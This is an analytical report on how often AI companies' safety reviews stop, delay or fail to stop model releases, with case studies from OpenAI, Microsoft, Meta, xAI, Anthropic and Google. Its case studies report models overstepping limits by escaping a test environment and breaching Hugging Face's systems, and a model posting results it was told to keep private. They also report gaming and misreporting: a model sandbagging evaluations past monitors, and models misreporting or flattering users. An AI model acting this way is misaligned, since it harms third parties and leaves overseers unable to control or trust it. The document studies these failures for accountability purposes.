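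Owning shares can also discourage employees from speaking out, even if they have signed no agreement, because revealing a danger at a listed company may reduce the value of their own savings. IBTimes UK noted that Anthropic's shares fell below their offer price for the first time in early trading on the day of the Axios report, although nobody has shown that the report caused the fall. Anthropic employees who sell their shares once they are free to do so will have less to lose by speaking out.

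Others worry about losing influence. Gladstone AI spoke to more than 200 experts, including staff at frontier companies, some of whom privately shared serious concerns. One described a "lax approach to safety" driven by a wish not to slow down. Many of them thought that going public would end their ability to affect important decisions, TIME reported in March 2024. This reasoning is sound for someone who does have influence, but it can also keep a person silent for years while they wait for an internal argument that they then lose.

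Less wealthy engineers find it harder to risk their jobs. Widder and colleagues heard from people who had families to support or who could lose their right to stay in the United States if they lost their jobs. One man felt able to act because he had received life insurance money after his father's death. Quitting didn't always help, since some companies hired a replacement.

### Whistleblower protection

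The law usually protects employees who report lawbreaking better than those who report a danger that breaks no law. In 2024 the United States had no whistleblower law written for AI companies, and *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) noted that American protections were generally stronger for government employees than for private-sector workers. The EU's AI Act is more explicit and includes a right to complain to a regulator about violations.

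California's SB 53 now fills part of this gap. US securities law also protects employees of listed companies who report suspected fraud against investors. An Anthropic employee who believed the company had lied in its prospectus about how it tests models could report that with some protection. But a researcher who thinks a release is too risky may have nothing to report under securities law if the release is legal and honestly described.

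Beri and Baker (2026), in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, examined 30 whistleblowers in 15 industries between 1978 and 2020. They concluded that a programme for AI would work better if it paid whistleblowers, protected them, let them report anonymously and had enough staff to follow up. Payment seems especially relevant in AI, because few other industries give ordinary employees so much to lose in shares. A reward large enough to offset a loss of millions of dollars might also attract weak claims, which is one reason the programme would need staff to investigate them.

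### How often do safety staff lose the argument?

The people who speak out aren't a representative sample, and their accounts can overstate or understate the problems. Someone who resigns in protest is probably unhappier than the colleagues who stay, and a tester whose recommendation the company accepted has little reason to call a reporter. But some of the people with the most serious complaints stay silent because of confidentiality agreements, their visas or the hope of keeping influence. The interview studies have the same problem. Ali and colleagues contacted over 150 people to get 25 interviews, and many of those who declined mentioned non-disclosure agreements or advice from company lawyers. Widder and colleagues warned that they couldn't tell from their volunteers how common any concern was.

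Larger surveys add only a little evidence. A 2024 survey of 421 software developers, which IT Brew (2026) described, found that over half had regretted the social impact of a project at their current company. But a developer may regret a project without having objected to it, and most of those surveyed don't work on frontier AI.

In a survey cited by Ali and colleagues, 80% of people who audit algorithms said they had made recommendations that nobody carried out. That figure counts an auditor whose clients ignored one recommendation out of fifty the same as one whose clients ignored all fifty, so it shows that many auditors have been ignored, but not how often.

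To work out how often executives act on safety staff's recommendations, someone would need a record of each recommendation and what executives did about it. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group makes such recommendations, but the company hasn't promised to publish them.

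## Releases that safety review stopped, delayed or restricted

Outsiders have no record of what safety reviewers recommended, so they have to start from the releases that visibly changed. The two best publicly documented cases are both from OpenAI. It released GPT‑6 Astra in September 2026 after slowing work on it for several weeks, and later that month it decided not to release the follow-up, GPT‑6.1 Astra. Both decisions came after a July security incident that OpenAI says did not involve Astra.

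### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well two of its models could attack computer systems. To see the most they could do, it had made them less likely to refuse harmful requests and had left off the classifiers that guard its public products. The models escaped the test environment, got into Hugging Face's production systems and took answers to the test from its database. OpenAI (2026) disclosed this on 21 July. One model was a version of GPT‑5.6 Sol, which the company had already released, and the other was a more capable research prototype.

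Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summarised a technical report that OpenAI published in August. The prototype was mainly responsible for the break-in. OpenAI's agents ran their own code on 41 Hugging Face servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also read 956 secrets stored inside OpenAI, including login credentials.

In about late May, an OpenAI team noticed agents using the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity, and the staff on call investigated and decided that the evaluation could continue. OpenAI later conceded that some of these warning signs could have triggered an earlier response. The staff on call misjudged how serious the alert was. They apparently had the authority to stop the test, so a stronger veto wouldn't have helped.

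The day before OpenAI disclosed the break-in, it said it had pulled back another unreleased model, known for its mathematical results, according to Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why*. Among other things, the model had publicly posted test results that OpenAI had told it to keep private. Steven Adler, the former OpenAI researcher, compared such incidents to a new aeroplane crashing during a test flight onto people who weren't passengers. A review just before launch can't prevent this kind of accident, because the model may do damage long before anyone proposes to release it.

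### How OpenAI slowed GPT‑6 Astra

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| 21 July | Disclosed the break-in and tightened its research systems |
| Soon after the break-in | Paused some frontier training for two weeks, including some of Astra's |
| 7 August | Said it couldn't rule out that Astra had Critical cyber capability, and paused internal Astra work that didn't meet new security rules |
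| 18 August | Announced the two-week pause, and said its largest training run was still on hold |
| 28 August | Restarted that run |
| 1 September | Rated Astra Critical, and judged its safeguards good enough for release |
| 3 September | Released Astra to selected organisations, with ChatGPT subscribers and developers to follow within days |

OpenAI explained in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the larger runs it had held back, including the one it restarted on 28 August, were for future versions of Astra. Stopping them may have slowed those later models, but it can't have done much to delay the version that went on sale six days after the restart. The two-week pause is more relevant to that release because it covered some of the training for Astra itself.

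OpenAI reached its conclusion about Astra's cyber capability from preliminary evidence on the evening of 6 August and published it the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). No OpenAI model had reached the Critical level before. Over the following weeks, Astra scored 100% on a public test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the answers, so it built a new test from 20 more recent flaws, and Astra again did far better than GPT‑5.6 Sol. In tests led by human experts, Astra also found previously unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and built working attacks from them.

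As a result, OpenAI limited the most advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers at first, trained Astra to refuse more requests for help with attacks, and added monitors that can stop a task if the model seems to be exceeding its permissions. OpenAI warned customers that these checks would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to security. It expected more of these interruptions at launch than it wanted in the long run.

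In OpenAI's tests of attempts to trick a model into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT‑5.6 Sol. That is a large improvement, but the figures compare two different models, so they don't show how much of it came from the August work. Measuring that would require comparing Astra in early August with Astra at launch.

### Did the safety finding cause the changes?

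The first test for crediting a change to safety review is whether the company had a launch plan, and OpenAI clearly had some kind of plan. A White House official told Axios that the company had informed the government of "plans to delay the release" (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). But Axios also noted that the timing of the release had been unclear, so outsiders can't tell how late Astra was. OpenAI released Astra 44 days after it disclosed the break-in, so measures it took from then on can't have delayed the launch by more than about six weeks. The delay they caused was probably shorter, since the model was still in development when they began.

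The safety finding has an exact date, and OpenAI restricted Astra within a day of it. The company was following its existing rule on Critical models, so it is less likely to have invented the reason afterwards.

Politics is the most obvious rival explanation. TechSpot pointed out that just over a week before the 18 August announcement, Senator Bernie Sanders had threatened Senate action against companies that didn't slow down. His threat may have influenced how prominently OpenAI announced its slowdown, but it is a poor explanation for the 7 August restrictions, which probably came first. OpenAI also had a reason to keep its researchers happy. Several senior safety staff had already left, including Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, argued in Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* that more researchers would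 have left without a pause.

If Freedman is right, the safety staff influenced the decision even if executives cared only about retaining them. I would still consider the two parts of the slowdown separately.

The break-in is enough to explain the training pause, because OpenAI had just learned that it couldn't contain its own models. It explains much less well why the company restricted Astra's cyber abilities at launch. OpenAI believed that the safeguards on its public products would already have prevented the July incident, yet it gave Astra stronger safeguards and still limited access to its most advanced cyber abilities. The restriction is therefore good evidence that a safety finding changed a product, and somewhat stronger evidence than the delay.

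OpenAI also released Astra despite knowing that its written reasoning was harder to monitor than GPT‑5.6 Sol's. The company admitted this in its *Safety overview* (2026), which also reported that Astra could deliberately do badly on an evaluation without detection when testers told it to evade its monitors. OpenAI argued in its defence that Astra was less likely than Sol to misbehave. When the company simulated more than 54,000 of its own coding tasks, monitors flagged serious misbehaviour about half as often with Astra as with Sol. But British government testers found Astra more likely than Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks in a simulation, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*.

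### What rivals did in August

Anthropic did not slow down when OpenAI did. On 14 August, four days before OpenAI announced its training pause, Anthropic said it wouldn't need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. Axios called this a role reversal, since Anthropic had usually been the more cautious of the two in public.

That summer, Anthropic and Meta both disclosed that their models had broken into real systems during testing. Anthropic had given its models internet access by mistake, so they hadn't needed to escape the test environment. That makes the models' behavior less alarming, but the mistake still reflects badly on the people running the test. Anthropic may have been right that its safeguards were good enough, but six months earlier it had dropped its pledge to pause, and it was preparing to sell shares.

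Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* reported that Anthropic, Meta and Google all announced updates to their leading models the week Astra came out. These updates must have been in preparation during August, so there's no sign that OpenAI's slowdown led anyone else to hold back. Dario Amodei's call for a slower pace, on 12 September, and Anthropic's own training delay both came later.

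OpenAI slowed down alone for several weeks and still launched what it described as its most capable widely available model. A six-month slowdown would have hurt it much more, because three rivals had new models.

### Why OpenAI held back GPT‑6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to release GPT‑6.1 Astra in ChatGPT and its coding agent, Codex, in October. On 28 September the Wall Street Journal reported that the company had called off the release, and OpenAI confirmed it the same day.

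The model had done badly at keeping to what the user had allowed and at being honest about its work. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, it sometimes carried on with a task without asking for permission, and turned to outside tools when that could be unsafe. It also gave users less reliable accounts of what it had and hadn't done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar" in either area.

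This case does better on the attribution tests than any other. OpenAI had planned to launch named products in a particular month, although the date comes from the Journal's reporting and not from a public announcement. Jain tied the decision to particular test failures. OpenAI gave little detail about them, and Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford said it hadn't publicly explained what the two terms meant (Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*).

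Several other things were going on that week, and they might have made the decision easier:

- OpenAI had paused training of its most capable models the week before, after an agent in training reached a public chatbot on 20 September. But the company said a different model was responsible, as Mint reported.
- Technology executives were due to meet President Trump the next day, as Beaumont, in *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns*, noted. Holding back a model made OpenAI look responsible just before the meeting.
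- GPT‑6 Astra had been out for only 25 days, so customers already had a new model, and OpenAI gave up less than it would have by holding back a whole new generation.

None of these explains why OpenAI held back this model. It released the smaller GPT‑6.1 Sol at its developer conference on 29 September, according to Webtekno's *OpenAI, GPT-6.2 Astra ve GPT-6.2 Sol Modellerini ChatGPT ve Codex’e Getirdi*. A company that only wanted to look careful could have held back both. We would expect OpenAI to release one and not the other if its review judged each model on its results.

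A shortage of computing power could produce the same pattern, because smaller models need less of it, but it doesn't seem to explain OpenAI's decision. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* reported that OpenAI planned to keep using the same base model for later versions of GPT‑6.

### Staying within scope and avoiding "laziness"

Jain also told CBS News that there is a trade-off between staying within scope and avoiding "laziness", or giving up when a task gets difficult. GPT‑6.1 Astra was less prone to this than earlier models.

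Suppose a company asks an AI agent to pay 40 invoices, and one of them is above the amount the agent may approve. The company wants the agent to pay the other 39 and ask about that one. An agent that gives up too easily would stop there and leave the remaining invoices unpaid, while one that oversteps its scope would pay all 40. If OpenAI rewards a model in training for finishing more of its tasks, the model may learn to push through real obstacles, such as a confusing form, and also through limits that somebody set on purpose. The technical report on the July break-in described something similar. Agents learned to look for workarounds when their assigned tools didn't work, and OpenAI's training sometimes rewarded them for it, Axios reported.

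The agent that pays all 40 invoices is both a safety problem and a bad product, even more so if it then tells the customer that it followed the approval limit. A product manager with no interest in AI safety might have held back GPT‑6.1 Astra for fear of angering business customers. So although the case passes the other tests easily, we can't rule out that ordinary quality control would have led to the same decision.

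However, OpenAI also had a commercial reason to release the model. It was better at finishing difficult work, which customers pay for, and OpenAI could have advertised that. Someone had to decide that the improvement wasn't worth the overstepping. Jain's public account suggests that safety staff at least took part in that decision, but leaves unclear whether anyone argued for launching.

The motives would be much easier to separate if a model were excellent for its users and dangerous only to other people. The restriction on GPT‑6 Astra comes closer to this case. Security professionals would have paid for the model's full abilities, and many of the people an attacker might have harmed weren't OpenAI's customers. OpenAI gave some buyers a worse product to protect outsiders, although it also protected itself from blame for an attack.

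### The model that replaced it

OpenAI launched GPT‑6.2 Astra on 17 November, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). Customers who would have had a new Astra in October therefore waited 17 to 47 days longer, depending on which day in October OpenAI had intended to release it.

Engadget wrote that OpenAI had cancelled GPT‑6.1 Astra, while Beaumont wrote that the company had delayed it. OpenAI later cited the model as an example of holding something back when it needs "more time to meet our safety standards". The model counts as blocked on the release outcome scale because a successor replaced it, though for customers the effect was closer to a delay of a few weeks.

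GPT‑6.2 Astra may not have fixed all the problems with GPT‑6.1 Astra, which had failed in two areas, including honest reporting. OpenAI found that the new model did about as well as GPT‑6 Astra on most alignment tests, but was more likely to leave out obstacles it knew about when reporting its work. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Zvi Mowshowitz thought the similar scores probably meant OpenAI was losing ground, because the new model showed more signs of knowing when it was being tested.

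He may be right, but the results also fit an explanation more favorable to OpenAI: GPT‑6.1 Astra was much worse than either of the models that shipped. OpenAI would have to publish all three models' scores on the same tests to settle this. Until it does, we know that the company held back one model for falling below its standard, but not whether the next one met the same standard.

### Smaller and older cases

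In February 2019, OpenAI held back a model over fears of misuse for the first time. The model, GPT‑2, could write passable paragraphs on almost any subject, and the company feared people would use it for fake news and spam. It published a small version at once and larger ones in stages, then released the full model that November after finding no strong evidence of misuse. By then, two researchers at Brown University had built and published a copy. Critics called the staged release a publicity stunt. It restricted a product on safety grounds, but OpenAI acted on a general worry rather than a test result.

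In July 2025 OpenAI's Sam Altman postponed the release of an open-weight (downloadable) model for the second time in about four weeks, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI Indefinitely Delays Open-Weight Model Launch*. He said the first delay was due to an unexpected research result and the second was for extra safety tests. The tests mattered more than usual because a company can't take back a model once people have downloaded it. OpenAI may also have wanted time to improve its model, because the Chinese company Moonshot AI released a strong open model that same week. OpenAI released its model in early August, so the second delay lasted less than a month.

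ChatGPT's "adult mode" is a much less clear case. Altman had promised erotic conversations for verified adults by December 2025, but OpenAI postponed them and then shelved the project indefinitely in March 2026. Newser's *OpenAI Drops Plan to Release Erotic Chatbot*, relaying the Financial Times, reported that employees and investors had worried about risks to children and about users becoming emotionally dependent. OpenAI said it wanted to do long-term research first because there was so little data on the effects. There was a public launch date but no safety finding, since OpenAI stopped partly because it didn't know what the effects would be. Investors' worries alone could also have been enough to stop the project. A cautious reviewer would probably still count the case as a success.

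In April 2026, Anthropic offered Claude Mythos Preview only to selected technology and cybersecurity firms because the model was so good at hacking. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) described Anthropic as the first AI company to take this approach with a new model, although OpenAI's handling of GPT‑2 was a partial precedent. Two days after Anthropic's announcement, Axios reported that OpenAI was finishing a cybersecurity product for a small set of partners. Since the product was nearly complete, OpenAI had probably started work on it before the announcement. In June, Anthropic released a safer version of Mythos more widely. Safety may not have been the only reason for the limited release, since restricting access also saves computing power and makes a model sound impressive. Still, Anthropic gave up sales to everyone outside the selected group for about two months.

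Governments, like safety teams, can stop, delay or restrict a release. Stan (2026) reported in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model’s release* that the Trump administration asked OpenAI in June 2026 to stagger the release of GPT‑5.6 over security concerns, with officials approving access customer by customer. From outside, this looks much like the restricted launch of GPT‑6 Astra, and without the press reports, observers could easily have attributed it to OpenAI's reviewers. Officials also imposed the export restrictions that took Claude Fable 5 off the market that month.

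Anthropic mentioned in November 2026 that it had delayed a model's pretraining by six weeks. It is unclear whether this counts as a delayed release, because it happened at the start of the model's development, many months before any launch, and the company could make up some of the time later.

| Case | Result | Launch plan | Earlier safety finding | Other possible causes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT‑2, 2019 | Restricted for nine months | No public date | General fear of misuse | Publicity |
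| OpenAI's open-weight model, July 2025 | Delayed by under a month | Summer 2025 | None, more tests needed | A rival's launch |
| ChatGPT's adult mode, March 2026 | Blocked | December 2025, then postponed | None, too little data | Investors' concerns |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Restricted | No public date | Strong hacking ability | Computing costs, publicity |
| GPT‑5.6, June 2026 | Restricted | General release | Government's security concerns | US government's request |
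| GPT‑6 Astra, September 2026 | Delayed, restricted and modified | Yes, but no public date | Possible Critical cyber capability, 6 August | The July break-in, political pressure |
| GPT‑6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Blocked | October 2026 | Failed tests on scope and honesty | Ordinary quality control |
| Anthropic's pretraining, 2026 | Training delayed, effect on release unknown | No public date | None with a date | Hard to judge |

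### How much credit do the companies deserve?

Andrea Baronchelli, who studies complex systems at City St George's, University of London, thought OpenAI was right to withhold GPT‑6.1 Astra but found it odd that anyone would debate the decision. Nobody asks whether a carmaker should sell a car whose brakes sometimes fail, he told the Science Media Centre. It seems fair, as a moral judgement, to treat holding back a model that fails its tests as the least a company can do. OpenAI's decision is still informative, because several of the employees who spoke to reporters doubted that executives would choose safety over profit.

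Other critics cared more about who makes the decision. Barez welcomed the decision but wanted independent oversight, so that such choices wouldn't depend on a voluntary process. Denis Newman-Griffis of the University of Sheffield said that the more AI companies talk about slowing down, "the less change we see". Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, had asked a court to stop OpenAI from training new models without independent oversight. According to Engadget, Uthmeier said Altman could join the request if he meant what he said about slowing down. A law covering all AI companies would avoid an objection Altman could reasonably raise to the court order, that it would make OpenAI fall behind its competitors.

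The launch dates partly support the sceptics. OpenAI wrote on 18 November that its new requirements slow the pace of its releases. In the preceding 75 days, it had launched GPT‑6 Astra, then GPT‑6.1 Sol, then both GPT‑6.2 models. It might have released more without the requirements, but customers are very unlikely to have noticed a slowdown.

Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, argued that pacing means giving developers "enough time" to meet a reasonable safety standard, Axios reported. She would not judge the company by the length of its delays. A four-week delay that fixes the problem is better than a six-month delay that doesn't. This is sensible, but outsiders then have to take the company's word that the problem is fixed. Freedman expected the length and strength of these efforts to depend on market pressure and on how hard it is to check a model's alignment from inside the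 company.

California made a broader accusation when it sued OpenAI in November, alleging an internal culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability", as quoted by ITPro. The two Astra decisions are evidence against this, but only for releases. In June, OpenAI's staff let the evaluation continue after the monitoring tool raised its alarm, even though no launch was at stake and stopping would have had little downside for the company.

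## Releases that went ahead despite warnings or shortened testing

Companies have also released products despite doubts inside the company, or after giving testers less time than they wanted. The best-documented case is a version of ChatGPT that flattered its users, because OpenAI published a detailed account of its mistake.

### The update that flattered users

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT‑4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, and the new version agreed with people far too readily, a behavior researchers call sycophancy. It praised users, endorsed their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces the problem to the reward signals used in reinforcement learning, which score each answer on qualities such as correctness, safety and helpfulness. The model learns to give answers that score well overall.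 The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thinks that this and other changes together weakened the main signal, which had limited the sycophancy.

In an invented example, the main signal gives a candid answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.5, while users' ratings give them 0.4 and 0.9. If the main signal has 80% of the weight, the candid answer scores higher, at 0.72 to 0.58. If the weights are equal, the flattering answer scores higher, at 0.70 to 0.60. Adding a sensible signal can therefore reverse what a model learns.

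OpenAI ran several checks before launch:

| Check | What it found |
|---|---|
| Automated tests of ability and behaviour | Results generally looked good |
| Trial with a small number of users | They seemed to like the new version |
| Hands-on testing by experienced staff | Some disliked the change in tone, and some felt the model was slightly off |
| Test for flattery | OpenAI didn't have one |

The user trial was unlikely to catch the problem because it measured thumbs-up ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. OpenAI had just trained the model partly to earn thumbs-up ratings, and people who enjoy flattery will rate a flattering model highly.

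OpenAI put the good metrics ahead of the testers' unease and launched, a decision it later called "the wrong call". Although the testers were experts in how models should behave, none of them had explicitly reported flattery, so this is a weak example of a company overruling a safety warning. The lack of a sycophancy test is harder to excuse, because OpenAI staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT‑4o for some time and its researchers were studying users' emotional reliance on the model, but none of this work was part of the launch process.

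OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. By Sunday the problem was obvious. Staff changed the model's standing instructions that night, and on Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so even a mistake that lasted less than a week could reach many people.

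OpenAI then changed its review rules. Until then, the tests that could block a launch had mostly covered harm by malicious users, while tests for deception and made-up facts were used more to track progress. OpenAI promised to treat deception, unreliability and bad personality traits as reasons to block a launch, even if the only evidence was testers' impressions and the user trial looked good. It also added tests for sycophancy, planned to let volunteers try some updates early, and said it would announce even subtle updates. It hadn't announced this update in advance because it expected users to notice little difference.

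About 17 months later, OpenAI held back GPT‑6.1 Astra partly because the model gave unreliable accounts of its own work. The new rule covers this kind of problem, which might not have stopped a launch under the old process. OpenAI had other reasons to be careful by then, including the Hugging Face break-in, so the rule doesn't fully explain the decision. Still, a public failure seems to have strengthened the position of later reviewers.

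### A week to test GPT‑4o

GPT‑4o's original launch, in May 2024, had also caused trouble inside OpenAI. It was the company's first big chance to use the Preparedness Framework it had published five months earlier. The Washington Post reported that July, in a story the Sun Journal reprinted, that testers had squeezed the framework's tests for catastrophic risks into a single week to meet a launch date set by OpenAI's leaders. Some staff complained. OpenAI had invited employees to a launch party before testing began, and one person told the Post, "We basically failed at the process." Fortune (2024), also citing unnamed sources, reported that the tests took nine days.

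OpenAI replied that it "didn't cut corners" but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful. It had held back some of the model's multimedia features for more safety work, and promised to allow more time in future. A member of the Preparedness team said a week had been enough to complete the tests but agreed that the schedule was tight.

GPT‑4o also received testing beyond that week. More than 100 outside testers, who between them spoke 45 languages, had access to various versions of the model for several months before launch, according to OpenAI's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*. This is consistent with the Post's account, because outsiders can spend months finding faults in early versions while the company leaves only a few days for the formal danger tests on a version close to the final one. Those last tests matter because further training can change what a model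 does.

The Preparedness team had planned for the shortage of time. In April its representative agreed with Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, that if the tests revealed anything alarming, the company would launch an earlier version of GPT‑4o that the team had already tested. The team rehearsed the tests and booked human evaluators in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. It also warned the Safety Advisory Group that the group would have little time to read the results.

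This plan was clever because it let safety staff change what OpenAI launched without having to win an argument about the launch date. But it could work only if a week of testing was enough to reveal a problem and a hurried advisory group recognised it.

The staff who complained had expected GPT‑4o to pass, and it did. In August, OpenAI published ratings that put the model's risk at low in three areas and medium in the fourth, persuasion, which its rules allowed. That is some reassurance, but a hurried test is more likely to miss a danger. William Saunders's remark about "rushed and not very solid" safety work is often quoted alongside this case, but it is weaker evidence than it looks. He had resigned in February, before the final tests of GPT‑4o, and was describing a pattern he had noticed rather than this launch.

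These events are now history. OpenAI has since rewritten the framework, and it reviews models at more stages than it did in 2024.

### The Deployment Safety Board

Microsoft's test of GPT‑4 in India came even earlier. Microsoft was OpenAI's main investor and partner, and the two companies had set up a joint Deployment Safety Board. OpenAI (2023) told the British government that the board approved decisions by either company to deploy models above a certain level of ability. Microsoft dates the board's procedures to 2021, well before any law required them. GPT‑4 was the first model they covered.

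In 2022, before the public had heard of GPT‑4, Microsoft tested an early version in Bing in India without the board's approval, which the companies' own rule required.

The public learned of this in June 2024, when former OpenAI employee Daniel Kokotajlo described it to the New York Times. Microsoft denied it at the time, according to Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* Microsoft later admitted that the test had taken place, according to a letter to Sam Altman from two members of Congress, Warren and Trahan (2024). They asked him for a list of every time an OpenAI product had bypassed safety review.

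OpenAI's directors hadn't heard about the test from Altman either. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, which summarises part of a book by the journalist Keach Hagey, reports that Altman also told them the joint board had approved three controversial additions to GPT‑4. Helen Toner, one of the directors, later discovered that it had approved only one. If that account is right, the directors thought a safeguard was working when it wasn't. According to Tong, reporting for Reuters, OpenAI's chairman, Bret Taylor, responded to Toner's wider criticism of Altman by saying a review had concluded that concerns about product safety weren't the reason the board fired him in 2023. That response doesn't address the account of the three approvals.

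The India test probably did little harm. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* reports that Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI researcher, testified in the lawsuit that the model didn't present a huge risk. She objected because companies need to get into the habit of following safety procedures before their models become dangerous. When a company skips a review because it is sure the product is harmless, it also makes a decision that belongs to the reviewers.

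Fortune (2023) found that users in India appeared to have encountered a hostile version of Microsoft's Bing chatbot in a test months before its launch, although nobody has shown that they were using GPT‑4. Microsoft might have learned something useful if it had treated the test as a warning. Semafor criticised the company for not initially disclosing that it had tested the chatbot in India, or what it had learned there.

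Microsoft launched the chatbot more widely in February 2023. Business Today (2023), citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that it did so despite OpenAI's warning against rushing GPT‑4 into Bing. The chatbot's replies to users soon included insults, lies and sulking, as well as a declaration of love to a New York Times columnist. Microsoft responded by limiting the chatbot's replies. This time the warning had reached the people in charge, but they may have discounted it because ChatGPT competed with Bing for users, which gave OpenAI a commercial reason to issue it.

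### Meta's chatbots and children

In August 2025 Reuters published parts of an internal Meta document that set out what the company's chatbots could say. The document allowed them to have romantic or "sensual" conversations with children. Meta's legal, policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved it.

Meta confirmed that the document was genuine but said the examples were mistaken and inconsistent with its policies. It removed the examples after Reuters asked about them. Later that month, it said it would train its chatbots to avoid romantic conversations with teenagers and discussions of suicide and self-harm. The speed of these changes suggests the rules weren't technically hard to fix. Testing whether the chatbots followed the rules wouldn't have caught the problem, because the rules themselves were wrong.

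Some of Meta's child-safety staff warned in early 2024 about chatbots built for romantic role-play, according to a Reuters report on emails made public in January 2026. New Mexico had filed the emails in its lawsuit against Meta over harm to children. The state alleged that Mark Zuckerberg had rejected the staff's proposals for tighter limits, including parental controls. Meta accused the state of choosing documents selectively and said the same records showed Zuckerberg directing that younger users shouldn't have access to explicit chatbots.

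Both accounts could be partly true, since a chief executive can forbid the most explicit material and still refuse stronger limits. If the state's version is accurate, this is a much clearer example of an overruled warning than the flattery update, because the safety staff had identified the problem and proposed a solution, and the person who refused it controls most of the company's votes.

### Grok

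xAI's chatbot, Grok, had three public failures in less than a year. In May 2025 it began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in answers to unrelated questions. xAI said that somebody had changed Grok's instructions without authorisation and got round its review process. It promised to publish the instructions and to stop employees from changing them without a review.

In July Grok praised Adolf Hitler on X, the social network that xAI owned. xAI apologised and said that a change to the code around the model, live for 16 hours, had led Grok to copy the tone of extremist posts. The change had brought back instructions that encouraged Grok not to worry about offending people, and xAI removed the code. The company launched its next model, Grok 4, the day after the posts and published a safety report on it about six weeks later.

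Around the new year, X users began asking Grok to undress people in photographs, and it often did. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok had made about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including some 23,000 that appeared to show children. X limited image generation to paying subscribers on 9 January, and within a week said it had blocked edits that put real people in revealing clothes. Musk said that he knew of no naked images of minors made by Grok and that Grok refused illegal requests.

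In the third failure, the loose limits look more like a product decision than an oversight. People had been misusing image tools in this way for years, and xAI had offered a "spicy" mode for sexual content since the previous summer. CNN reported, citing an unnamed source, that Musk had complained to staff about the restrictions on Grok's image tool in the weeks before the scandal, and that several of xAI's few safety staff had recently left. One anonymous source is not enough to prove that he overruled his staff.

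Three months later Musk testified against OpenAI. He presented himself as a leading advocate of AI safety, according to Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026), and argued that people trying to make money from AI shouldn't control it. When OpenAI's lawyers questioned Campbell, she conceded that, in her "speculative opinion", OpenAI's approach to safety was better than xAI's, TechCrunch reported.

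### Google's late report on Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in late March 2025 without the safety report that usually accompanies a major release, so for weeks the public didn't know whether anything had gone wrong. Fortune (2025) reported that critics accused Google of breaking promises it had made at the White House in 2023 and at an international summit in 2024.

The first document, Google's six-page *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), came out on 16 April. One AI governance expert called its information on safety tests "meager". In it, Google promised a separate report on dangerous capabilities, and a fuller technical report once the model family became generally available. A 17-page addition followed on 28 April, more than a month after the model's launch. According to TIME, Google concluded in the addition that the model had become significantly better in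 areas such as hacking but wasn't yet dangerous.

Google told Fortune that any suggestion it had broken its commitments was inaccurate. Its defence depends partly on the label "preview", because the report wasn't late if a preview doesn't count as a full release. But the public, including attackers, could use the preview, so the label made little difference to the risk.

In August 2025, 60 British lawmakers signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking its pledges (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*). The campaign group PauseAI, which published the letter, complained that Google hadn't disclosed whether any government had tested the model, even when reporters asked. Google then told TIME that it had shared the model with the UK AI Security Institute and with outside experts, including Apollo Research.

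So Google may have tested Gemini 2.5 Pro properly and only published the report late. When it previewed Deep Think, a more powerful reasoning mode for the same model, Google wrote in *Gemini 2.5* that it was "taking extra time" for safety tests and expert advice, which shows it was willing to extend testing. But because the Gemini 2.5 Pro report was late, nobody outside Google could tell for a month whether the launch had been careful. OpenAI took even longer with GPT‑4o, publishing the full safety report almost three months after launch. California's SB 53 now requires such reports at launch.

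### Four ways a review can fail

Apart from Gemini, whose problem was disclosure, the cases involve four kinds of failure:

| What failed | Clearest case | What might have prevented it |
|---|---|---|
| No test existed | GPT‑4o flattery update, 2025 | A wider range of tests, and more weight on testers' impressions |
| The test was rushed | GPT‑4o launch, 2024 | A launch date that depends on the results |
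| The decider never got the warning | GPT‑4 test in India, 2022 | A technical block on deploying without approval |
| The decider overruled the warning | Bing launch, 2023; Meta's chatbots, on New Mexico's account | Someone independent who can refuse |

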